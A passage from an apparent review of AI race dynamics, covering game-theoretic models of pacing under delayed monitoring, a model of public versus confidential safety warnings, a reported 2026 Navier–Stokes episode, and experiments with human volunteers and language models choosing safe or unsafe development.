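| 0.35 | 30% | 0.64 |
| 0.40 | 33% | 1.13 |
| 0.45 | 36% | 1.96 |
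| 0.50 or more | at least 39% | any |

The tolerable lag in detecting cheating rises steeply with the danger, λ. At λ = 0.4, a firm that cheats unnoticed for 1.13 units of time ends up with profits a third higher than it would have in a level race, which is not quite enough to compensate for the risk of the race it starts. At λ = 0.5 and above, each firm would keep to the safe pace even if it could never observe the other's pace.

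The lags are in the model's own time units, which are hard to convert to calendar time. Over one unit, a racing firm would multiply its profits by 2.7 if its rival stood still. It also values a dollar due one unit from now at 37 cents. A fast-growing AI company might nearly triple its profits in a year, which suggests that a unit is about one year. But an investor who discounts at 10% a year values a dollar at 37 cents when it is due in ten years, which suggests that a unit is about ten years. If a unit is one year, the limits are about three and a half months at λ = 0.3 and thirteen and a half months at λ = 0.4. If it is ten years, they are nearly three years and about eleven years. The parameters are illustrative and are not a sound basis for setting a reporting deadline.

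In the model, whether pacing survives a lag depends heavily on the hazard, λ. If one unit of time is a year, a six-month lag, like the one before GPT-4's release, would undo pacing at λ = 0.3 but not at λ = 0.4. Nobody can measure the danger of frontier AI precisely enough to tell those two cases apart.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside each company. In this model, disclosure shortens the lag only if the news reaches the rival, so an evaluator who told only a regulator would not shorten it unless the regulator at least warned the rival that someone had sped up.

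Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments. But their model is one-shot, so they do not examine how competitors would check whether others were keeping a commitment.

The lag model probably understates the problem with internal systems, because it assumes that a capability produces neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. But a company that uses an unreleased model for research immediately gets some of the benefit and runs some of the risk.

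### Races that visibility does not stop

A firm in these models counts a disaster only as the loss of its own future profits. In the worked example, it therefore keeps racing at a 22% chance of disaster per time unit, however well it can see its rival. Most people would want it to stop at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to society, and legal liability might have a similar effect. A reporting rule alone doesn't change what the firm stands to lose in a disaster.

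Visibility can also come too late to make firms pause. Suppose two firms are level with each other and have both passed the safety threshold. To return to safety they must pause, which means forgoing growth while still exposed to the hazard. At λ = 0.4, the pacing strategy has them pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.32 time units. At λ = 0.3, the limit is about 0.12. If catching up would take longer, both keep racing, even though each is fully aware of what the other is doing.

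A shared view also doesn't guarantee that firms will choose the safe equilibrium. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so each firm also needs to expect the other to pace. Visibility can even support a dangerous bargain in which two firms take turns pushing ahead of safety, each relying on the other to give it a turn. Both can do better this way than by pacing if profits grow fast enough during a race to outweigh discounting and the hazard combined. *Racing to Ruin* similarly suggests that if firms could restart after stopping, the threat of a restart could hold them to an earlier stop, but could also sustain a race beyond τᴿ.

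Its ceiling also assumes that the danger ends when development does. If the technology stays dangerous afterwards, a firm that stops avoids only the further increase in risk. The firm then has no reason to stop if the hazard is severe but constant, and a higher level of background danger makes it race for longer because it has less left to lose.

Real evidence about a rival is also less clear than a signal that it has stopped. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving has proposed that a leading company pause unilaterally, on terms it sets itself, and resume training if others do not follow. Irving concedes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a conditional pause requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies seldom do. A rival that has cut its training runs might be pausing or waiting for new chips. Disclosure would help most if it let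 outsiders tell which.

### Seeing a rival's level and seeing its conduct

These results do not contradict the warning that Armstrong and colleagues drew from a one-shot race, because the two kinds of model involve different information. In a one-shot model, competitors see capability levels at a single moment. In the dynamic models, they can keep watching whether a rival is speeding up, slowing down or stopping. In the example of the two traders on the icy road, a trader in the one-shot race knows how good the other van is, while a trader in the dynamic race can see its brake lights.

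Learning a rival's position and being able to watch its progress have opposite effects on close rivals. In a one-shot race without luck, two competitors who learn that they are level abandon their precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, level firms on the safety threshold can pace for ever, because each would see the other pull ahead and could respond.

A capability report shows how advanced a developer's technology is, and a series of them shows how fast the developer is moving. Annual reports would be a poor compromise, because rivals would learn how close they are and then wait up to a year to see how the others responded. Rivals can also see a developer's conduct without seeing its capability level. The signal in *Racing to Ruin*, for example, reveals only that a firm has stopped, not how advanced its technology is.

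In both dynamic models, firms start with full knowledge of each other's capabilities, so no first report can shock them into cutting corners. The models therefore can't show which effect would dominate if a report had both.

The models also have no finish line, unlike the races that Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues studied. Profits accumulate indefinitely and rise smoothly with a firm's lead, so a firm that discovers cheating always has time to retaliate. If a few months of undetected work could secure a lead that no rival could challenge, retaliation would come too late for the threat of it to deter anyone. Monitoring would then have to reveal the work while rivals still had time to match it.

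## Models of public warnings and confidential reports

The models discussed so far take as given what competitors learn about each other. A real developer that finds a dangerous ability in one of its systems can warn the people able to defend against it, but a competitor may read the warning as a sign that the developer has moved ahead. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) raised this worry early.

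*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer deciding whether to issue a safety warning, knowing that a rival may respond. The model bears on how much disclosure rules should reward reporting, whether they should let developers report confidentially, and whether they should make reporting mandatory.

### The developer, the defenders and the rival

A developer tests a system, and with probability p the test produces verifiable evidence of a hazard. Only the developer knows whether its research has reached an advanced stage. Among developers that find a hazard, a share q are advanced. The share is lower among those that find none, because more capable systems more often prove dangerous. A developer with evidence can publish a warning or stay silent, and a developer without evidence cannot fake any.

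The warning confirms that the hazard exists and reveals nothing else. Defenders respond by patching software or tightening filters, which work equally well whether or not the developer is advanced.

The rival sees only whether there has been a warning, then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up, perhaps by bringing forward a training run. After a warning, speeding up is worth v − c − h to the rival, where v is the commercial gain from moving early, c is the ordinary cost, and h is the extra risk of rushing when the hazard is real. The gain is larger if the developer is advanced (vᴴ) than if it is not (vᴸ), because an advanced developer has a lead worth contesting.

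A warning therefore gives the rival one reason to hold back (the hazard) and one reason to hurry (the probable lead). Hurrying pays only if the rival puts the chance that the developer is advanced at u or higher, where

u = (c + h − vᴸ) / (vᴴ − vᴸ).

In Ding's worked example, vᴴ is 10, vᴸ is 0, and c and h are both 3, so u is 0.6. The share q is 0.7. With no news, the rival would expect to lose 1.4 by speeding up, so it keeps to its plan.

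The developer gains b − k from issuing a warning and loses K if the rival then speeds up. The benefit b is the reduction in the developer's own accident risk plus any outside reward, such as publicity, a subsidy or legal protection. The cost k covers work like validating the evidence and removing details that an attacker could use. It varies from case to case, with all values between 0 and 12 equally likely. The loss K is 3 for an advanced developer and 1 for any other.

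### Selective silence

Suppose b is 4. If the rival never responded, both kinds of developer would report whenever the cost was below 4, which is a third of the time. Advanced developers would then issue 70% of the warnings. Speeding up benefits the rival when that share is above 60%, so the rival would want to respond every time.

But if the rival did respond every time, an advanced developer would report only if the cost were below 1, and any other developer only if it were below 3. Advanced developers would then issue 44% of the warnings, too few to make speeding up worthwhile for the rival.

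The equilibrium lies between these extremes. The rival speeds up after 60.6% of warnings. Among developers that find a hazard, 18.2% of the advanced ones and 28.3% of the others issue a warning. Exactly 60% of warnings therefore come from advanced developers, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not. Given the same evidence, a developer facing a cost of 3 would warn if it were not advanced and stay silent if it were. The public is thus least likely to hear about hazards in the most advanced developers' systems.

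In general, if q is no higher than u, the rival never responds and warnings do only good. If q is above u, the rival speeds up with probability b/b†, where

b† = Kᴴ + (1 − q)u(Kᴴ − Kᴸ) / (q − u),

and Kᴴ and Kᴸ are the losses of the two kinds of developer. In the example, b† is 6.6. Once b reaches that level, reporting pays so well that enough advanced developers warn even though they expect pursuit every time, and pursuit becomes certain.

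Ding also solves a version in which the rival's cost of speeding up varies, for instance with how much spare computing power it has, and the developer can't observe that cost. Each rival then makes a definite choice that the developer can't predict, rather than responding at random, which may seem odd for a company. The main results hold with small changes.

### How far to reward reporting

Ding treats the hazard as a single accident that would hurt both companies. In the example, a warning lowers the accident's probability by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up while the hazard is present raises it by 4. A warning therefore reduces risk on balance if the chance that the rival speeds up is below 75%. Without warnings, the average probability of an accident is 3.6%.

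| Benefit of reporting, b | Advanced developers that report | Other developers that report | Pursuit after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 11.3% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18.2% | 28.3% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | +0.077 |

Voluntary warnings always reduce risk when there is no outside reward. The developer pays for the report and suffers from any pursuit, and its only possible benefit is a smaller chance of an accident, so it would report only if that chance fell after accounting for the rival's response. This reasoning fails if publicity or legal protection gives the developer another motive, or if the warning protects the developer's own customers while pursuit endangers other people.

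Some reward can still be worthwhile, because the developer ignores the harm an accident would do to everyone else. In the example, the best reward is b = 2.475. Larger rewards lead to more reports but also more pursuit, and above 4.95 the warnings do more harm than good. If the developer's own stake in avoiding an accident is large enough, the best outside reward is zero.

Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, also favour a moderate subsidy, though for a different reason. In their model, firms hold separate clues about whether a risky project is worthwhile and compete to invest first. Policies that push all firms to disclose can backfire, especially when competition is severe. The model does not include a shared accident, so the agreement with Ding is only suggestive.

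Officials would struggle to tell when a reward had become too large. As the reward b rises from 0.75 to 6.6, the probability of pursuit rises from 11% to 100%, but the share of warnings that come from advanced developers stays at 60%. An official who checked only that published warnings were accurate and came from the same mix of developers would notice no change. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with compulsory, confidential logs of test results to see which developers had stayed silent.

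### Adding a confidential channel

A confidential channel carries reports to a government or other trusted body without rivals seeing them. In Ding's example, a confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it lowers the probability of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3. The developer's benefit is therefore slightly smaller, at 3.75 instead of 4.

An advanced developer that reports confidentially gives up 0.25 but avoids an expected loss of 3 times the chance of pursuit. It is indifferent between confidential and public reporting when that chance is 0.25/3, or 8.3%. If pursuit were more likely, no advanced developer would warn publicly, so the rival would have no reason to respond to public warnings from other developers. If pursuit were less likely, all advanced developers would report publicly and the rival would respond every time.

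Adding the confidential channel cuts pursuit from 60.6% to 8.3% of public warnings. It also leads developers to report findings they would otherwise have withheld. Advanced developers now report 31.3% of their findings, about a third of those confidentially, while the others report 32.6%, all publicly. Accident risk falls by 0.159 percentage points, over six times the reduction from public warnings alone. Ding's formulas give a reduction of 0.125 points when the confidential channel is the only route. Keeping the public route is better here because public warnings reach more defenders.

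The confidential channel also changes the effect of rewards. With it in place, pursuit depends only on how much more a developer gains from a public report than from a confidential one, so rewarding both equally does not increase it. At b = 7, public warnings alone raised the risk by 0.077 points, but the same formulas give a fall of 0.284 points when both routes are open and equally rewarded.

Public warnings and confidential reports must earn the same outside reward. In the b = 4 case, if only public warnings earned it, the public route would be worth 3.5 more than the confidential one, so no developer would use the confidential channel. A law that protected companies for publishing hazards, but not for reporting them privately to an agency, would risk this outcome.

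### Compulsory reports

If every developer with evidence must publish it, advanced developers can no longer stay silent. The rival knows this, so it treats each report as a random draw from all hazard findings. When q is above u, as in the example, the rival speeds up after every report. Under Ding's parameters, accident risk then rises by 0.2 percentage points, a worse result than under any of the voluntary schemes above.

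Compulsory confidential reports do best, lowering the risk by 0.4 points. They reach fewer defenders than public reports, but they include all the findings and the rival learns nothing. If q were below u, however, rivals would not respond even to compulsory public reports, which would then do better because they reach more defenders. A legislator would therefore need to know whether competitors treat the average dangerous finding as strong enough evidence of a lead to act on, and nobody has measured this for AI.

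The example also assumes that companies run the same tests under any reporting rule. Ding notes that a duty to report may change which tests they run. A company that must disclose every hazard it finds has a reason to search less thoroughly, and neither type of mandatory report helps if the company has found nothing to report.

### Leaks, extra rivals and reports that reveal performance

In Ding's model, the confidential channel never leaks. When reporting is voluntary, only advanced developers use the channel, so a rival that learned a company had filed a report would know that the company was advanced, even without seeing the report. An agency running such a scheme would therefore have to protect the list of companies that had reported as carefully as the reports.

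Compulsory confidential reports avoid part of this problem because every developer with a finding files one. In the example, they still lower accident risk if fewer than half leak to the rival.

Some proposed channels for confidential reports would deliberately include rival developers. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that whoever discovers a dangerous capability should tell a coordinator, who would pass the information to defenders before it became public. The proposal borrows from cybersecurity, where researchers often report a software flaw privately so that its maker can fix it first. In the AI version, the defenders include other developers, which may need to check whether their own models have the same capability, but these companies are also the most likely to speed up in response. Publishing later would delay the rest of the industry's pursuit of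 the capability but might not prevent it.

The assumption of a single rival matters less for voluntary warnings than for compulsory public reports. Suppose there are three identical rivals, and each one that speeds up adds equally to the developer's loss and to the accident risk. With voluntary warnings at b = 4, each would respond a third as often as the single rival did, because advanced developers would go silent if the rivals responded more often. The expected number of rivals speeding up therefore stays at 0.606. Under compulsory public reports, developers cannot go silent, so all three rivals would respond to every report. Accident risk would then rise from 3.6% to 5.4%.

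This calculation assumes that each rival's gain from speeding up doesn't depend on what the others do, which is probably not quite right. Gan describes a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's fixed resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. Extra rivals could then make voluntary warnings more dangerous too.

Real warnings also tend to reveal a model's performance. When Anthropic warned about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published summaries of the model's test scores with the warning. Ding leaves such data out to isolate what a rival infers from the hazard alone. The data is easy to add back in the extreme case where a warning shows exactly whether the developer is advanced. The rival then speeds up after every warning from an advanced developer and ignores other warnings.

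Adding performance data to public warnings lowers the risk in Ding's example. At b = 4, only 8.3% of advanced developers with evidence would report it, but accident risk would fall by 0.048 percentage points, twice the reduction from bare warnings. Compulsory public reports would cut risk by 0.04 points if they included performance data, but would raise it by 0.2 points if they did not. When q is above u, bare warnings already alarm the rival, so performance data can only reassure it about some of them. When q is below u, bare warnings provoke nobody, and adding performance data would raise risk by prompting rivals to pursue the advanced developers. Removing capability information from safety reports is therefore not always safer.

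### When news of a lead discourages a rival

Everything so far assumes that the rival could still catch up. Ding notes that if an advanced developer's lead were insurmountable, news of it would make the rival less willing to invest. Advanced developers would then be most eager to speak.

Kocourek studied this kind of deterrence in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (2021), and again with Kováč in 2026. In the model, two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and each continuously chooses how hard to work. A firm can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without revealing the method, for example by filming a working prototype.

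When a firm reveals its progress, a rival that has not made its first breakthrough learns that it is behind and works less hard. If the rival has already made that breakthrough, it learns that the race is close and works harder. The firm also ends up knowing less than its rival, which will never reveal anything in return.

Firms therefore reveal a breakthrough at once only when research is hard enough that the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. In Kocourek's calculations, this happens when a firm with no competitor would expect to earn less than 26% of the patent's value, after costs and delay. Above 35%, firms never reveal, and in between they sometimes do. Firms always do better when revealing is optional than when it is compulsory, but this comparison counts only their profits because the model includes no accidents.

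In other models, a rival has further reasons to give up or continue. In Gill (2004), *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, a leader may disclose results that help its rival, because this signals commitment to the project and may persuade the rival to leave. By contrast, *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a model by Choi in which one firm's early success always benefits its opponent by showing that the problem is easier than it looked. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, studied drug trials and expected that rivals could respond either way, depending on the strength of the disclosing firm.

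Reports of progress probably do little to deter rivals among the leading AI developers. These developers are close to each other in the race, the prize is enormous compared with the cost of research, and a company that falls behind can reasonably hope to catch up within months. In Kocourek's model, firms keep quiet under these conditions. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, similarly find that excessive rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing interim breakthroughs. A small developer far behind might well drop out after reading a leader's report, but the same report would also reach the developer in second place.

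### The Navier–Stokes rumour

The one documented case of a frontier developer responding to a rumour about a competitor concerns a mathematics problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem was whether smooth motion can break down under these equations, and it was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

OpenAI recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its staff heard on 1 September 2026 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. The company set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and later concentrated on Navier–Stokes. The successful group had about 10,000 AI agents running at once, and it had a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Axios put the cost in the millions of dollars in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed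 by credit controversy* (2026). It also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too."

The rumour was partly wrong. Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI believed they had solved Navier–Stokes, and learned of the mistake only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. Secrecy did not prevent OpenAI from responding, but it meant that OpenAI responded to an exaggerated account of its competitor's work.

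The rumour's effect is less clear. OpenAI gave a second motive, a "step change" in the performance of the new model, which it had been training since 28 August. The company might have tried the model on famous problems within weeks even without the rumour. Buckmaster's account supports the timing. Scientific American quotes a statement in which Buckmaster said that OpenAI sent its prompt after information about the pair's work had reached the company. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes more of the statement, in which Buckmaster recalls that OpenAI took some time to answer when asked directly when it had sent the first prompt.

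Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed a research direction it learned about from the pair's work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that work before publication, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so a similar approach would not prove a leak. OpenAI may have responded to news that a competitor was ahead, which Ding's model covers, to news that the problem was solvable, which it does not, or to both.

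The episode also provides little evidence about safety. The rumour concerned an achievement and included no warning of a hazard that might have given OpenAI a reason to hold back. OpenAI applied an existing model to a new problem and says it kept its usual safeguards. There is no sign that the rumour led it to bring forward a training run, shorten testing or release a product early.

Ding recommends checking whether a rival had already planned an action, and whether the action is capability work or a defensive measure, before counting it as pursuit. A week after the Mythos warning, for example, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives cybersecurity defenders access to its models. OpenAI had been running the programme since February, although the expansion looked like a response to Anthropic. Wider access for defenders is also not the kind of acceleration that makes a race more dangerous.

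## Experiments with people and AI agents in simulated races

Experiments can show how competitors usually respond to news about each other, which a single rumour cannot, because researchers can run the same race hundreds of times and record every choice. The experiments most like an AI race let every player see everything, so they show how people treat a visible rival but not how their behaviour changes when a hidden rival becomes visible. A few economics experiments vary what rivals can see, but don't let players make choices about safety.

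### A race between paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Players also earn points each round: 1 each if both choose Safe, 2 each if both choose Unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe one. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever has gone furthest wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

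Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out all of that player's points. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90%. The rules imply these average earnings for a nine-round race.

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
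| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, the two players do slightly better if both are reckless. At 60% and 90%, they would do much better if both were careful. But the temptation to be reckless hardly changes with the maximum risk, since a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a careful rival still wins the whole prize and leaves the rival with 8.6 points.

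Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, recording them and the planned tests before collecting the data. This prevents researchers from trying many comparisons and then presenting the most striking one as if they had expected it. The first hypothesis was that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The second was that people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe.

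The data supported neither. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%. Their choice of gamble predicted almost nothing. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition after seeing the first results, and there the Unsafe share was higher, at 64.0%. But they ran the three conditions on different dates with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The maximum risk has no significant effect once the analysis accounts for nationality and the course of the race.

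### Copying a rival and falling behind

The findings in the paper's title and abstract are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after the preregistered tests failed. They may be true, but they need a new experiment to confirm them. They come from regressions on 2,888 choices by 338 participants, which estimate how the odds of choosing Unsafe vary with what has happened so far.

The clearest pattern is that people copy their rivals. In the fullest regression, the coefficient on a rival's previous Unsafe choice is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival played Safe would have about a 65% chance after the rival played Unsafe. This estimate applies when the player's own last choice was Safe and the two players are about level. The coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in a regression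 that gives each pair its own baseline tendency to choose Unsafe, so some of the apparent copying may come from differences between pairs.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the same full regression, the coefficient on being one step further ahead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), which would lower a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. If the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). Both figures apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect of being ahead is slightly positive. A simpler regression that gives position the same effect in every situation also produces a slightly positive estimate, though it is not significant. This may be because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so many of the leaders were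 already inclined to choose it.

The game's rules also give players who are behind a reason to be reckless that a real developer might not have. A player who expects to lose earns more points each round by choosing Unsafe, and only the winner faces the setback. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot model, too, only the winner can have an accident.

Copying matters for disclosure because the dynamic race models assume that rivals respond to what they see. The volunteers seemed to copy their rivals' choices, whether Safe or Unsafe, so visibility could spread either habit. All of them could see the rival's last choice, points, accumulated risk and position, so there was no comparison group without that information.

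### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested seven language models in the same two-player race. The models were Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and five small or fast models from OpenAI and Google. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Sonnet 5 at 22% and Opus 5 at 33%.

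Several models responded to the maximum risk far more than people did. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Gemini 3 Flash's share of Unsafe choices fell from 100% to 54% as the maximum risk rose. Each model also played much more uniformly than people did. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven typical patterns of play, people appeared in every pattern, while all of Opus 5's races fell into two.

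The models also differed in how much they seemed to respond to a rival. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each next choice from the state of the race. The rival's previous choice carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano. If companies let AI agents decide how fast to do research, a rule that works by making restraint visible would have little effect on agents that ignore their rivals' choices.

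In races with three, four and five players, Pham and colleagues tested only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model showed a steady effect of extra competitors, and the payoffs also changed with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), but the order reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk (50% when last and 63% when leading).

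That sensitivity to the prompt is the main reason for caution. Across the models tested, changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear whether models can follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The larger models may well do better, but their choices alone cannot confirm this. For now, language models are more useful for trying out an experiment cheaply than for predicting how a company's board would react to a rival's report.

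### Role-playing games about AI races

Role-playing games put players in a richer situation but give researchers less control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. There were usually four teams, which played the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Players included people from think tanks, university courses, AI companies and insurers, and at least 39 sessions had someone working or training in AI development or governance. Teams could keep their research and policy moves secret from each other.

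The companies almost always raced when all research was public, and when it was secret, the outcome often depended on who could hack whom. In quite a few games, the side in second place learned of the leader's progress from published research or spying, then attacked to stop it from completing a transformative AI system. In the race models covered so far, a laggard can speed up or cut precautions but cannot attack. Agreements to slow down were rare in the games, and usually at least one party secretly broke them.

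Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that rules requiring transparency, even if only towards government officials, could play a critical role, because outsiders were losing sight of what AI companies were doing. The games provide only weak support for this. The designers wrote the games' rules so that companies would outrun governments unless governments acted early, so the players' experience of being outrun was partly built in. The evidence is the recollection of three facilitators, who also helped design the game, decided the results of players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for 17 of the 43 sessions. Because teams chose what to keep secret, nobody can separate the effects of secrecy from those of the kind of team that chose it.

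### Experiments that vary what rivals can see

Economists have run controlled experiments on what rivals learn about each other, though these measure effort, not safety. In *Procuring New Ideas*, Bossard, Möller and Roux (2026) had two players compete over two stages. In each stage, a player could pay for a new idea of random value, and the best idea at the end won. Depending on the version of the experiment, players learned between stages either nothing about the rival's idea, only who was ahead, or the idea's exact value.

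The theory predicts that investment is highest with exact information when the prize is small compared with the cost of an idea, and with no information when the prize is large. The experimental results partly matched this. Showing players exact values instead of rankings weakened the effect of a larger prize on investment by about a third. But players with exact information invested more than the theory predicted. Those who were narrowly behind tried harder than they should have, and leaders responded by trying harder too. This is surprising because new ideas did not build on old ones. A player who was behind had to beat the leader's idea from scratch, so the size of the gap should not have mattered.

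In AI development, where each model builds on the last, a narrow gap is a better reason to try harder. The experiment therefore somewhat supports the worry that a capability report revealing a close race will push developers who are behind to try harder to catch up. Earlier evidence on public leaderboards is mixed. Bossard and colleagues cite an estimate that Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, would receive 21% fewer submissions without its leaderboard, and a laboratory study in which a leaderboard reduced investment.

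Disclosure can also discourage effort when it reveals failure. In *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, Deck and Kimbrough (2017) had 56 people, mostly students, choose repeatedly between a certain $6 and a chance to win up to $40 for an innovation that might be impossible. Contests that kept the first period's results private produced more innovation than those that published them. Players who see a rival fail have more reason to think the innovation is impossible. If the rival succeeded, the prize may already be gone. An AI developer that published its failed research might therefore slow its rivals down.

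Being behind seems to affect effort and caution differently. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, a laboratory experiment with complete information, tied players made the most effort and followers the least. Followers paid for extra effort whether or not they won, whereas a losing player in Fernández Domingos and Han's race faced no penalty for recklessness. A report showing that a developer is well behind might thus make it spend less on research and still cut its precautions, so an experiment that measures only effort could miss the harm.

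### A direct test of disclosure

Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency and monitoring among the features that future experiments should add. Testing the one-shot models would require a simpler game than theirs. Pairs of participants could play Armstrong and colleagues' race game for money, with the experimenter randomly assigning each pair to a condition where each player sees both players' capabilities or one where each sees only their own.

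The experiment should use two sets of payoffs for which Armstrong and colleagues' model makes opposite predictions. The model predicts that publishing capabilities makes disaster more likely when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 4, but less likely when enmity is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. If each pair played once and the experimenter counted disasters, the experiment would need about 95 pairs per group in the first case and 200 in the second to have an 80% chance of detecting the predicted differences. Recording the risk that each winner chose would probably require fewer pairs.

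A second experiment would have to separate knowing a rival's position from watching its conduct, because knowing positions can increase risk in the one-shot models, while the dynamic models depend on players seeing each other's conduct. Players could start a repeated race with random head starts. One group would see the rival's head start, another each of its Safe or Unsafe choices, a third both and a fourth neither. The group that saw both would help show whether close rivals race or hold back when they can also watch each other, which the models leave open. Random head starts would also show whether falling behind in itself makes people reckless.

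This design would need different payoffs from those in Fernández Domingos and Han's game. There, players can work out what a rival just did from their own points for the round, so hiding the rival's choices would achieve nothing unless the points were hidden too. An accident would also have to hurt both players, or neither would have a safety reason to want the other to be careful. The experimenter could then delay news of each choice by one round or three, to see how long the monitoring lag can be before players stop showing restraint.

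Testing Ding's model of safety warnings would require one more treatment, in which some players privately learn of a hazard and decide whether to report it, either to everyone or only to a referee who could reduce the danger. Ding predicts that players with a lead will be less willing than the rest to warn in public. If they turned out to be just as willing, there would be less need for a confidential channel.

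## Evidence from mandatory disclosure of patents and drug trials

Since 2000, three American rules have forced companies to publish research that many would have kept private for longer. One covered patent applications and two covered drug trials. Economists have used these rules to study what companies do when they learn how their rivals' research is going. A company might speed up, copy the rival, try something different, quit, or wait for more news.

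Comparing companies before and after a new rule cannot isolate the rule's effect, because other things change at the same time. Economists therefore look for a comparison group that the rule affected less, or not at all, over the same years. If outcomes in the two groups followed parallel trends before the rule and diverged when it took effect, the rule is the likely cause. This method is called difference-in-differences, and its reliability depends on how suitable the comparison group is.

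### Publishing patent applications after 18 months

Before November 2000, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. It never published rejected or withdrawn applications. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required publication 18 months after filing, as most other countries already did. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

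*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compares 316,563 US patent applications filed between 1998 and 2003 with their "twins", applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office, which had published applications at 18 months since 1977. The law changed the timing of publication only for the US applications. If the inventions had become more important, later inventors should have cited both twins more. Instead, the US applications gained 14.7% more citations relative to their twins over the ten years after publication, and the citations came sooner. Citations to the European twins did not fall, so inventors had not merely switched from citing the European document to citing the US one.

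The design assumes that inventors who file in the US do not read everything the European office publishes. The more they read, the less new information the law gave them, and the more the estimate understates the effect of disclosure. Consistent with this, Hegde and colleagues found larger effects when they used twins filed in Japan, whose text is harder for most foreigners to read.

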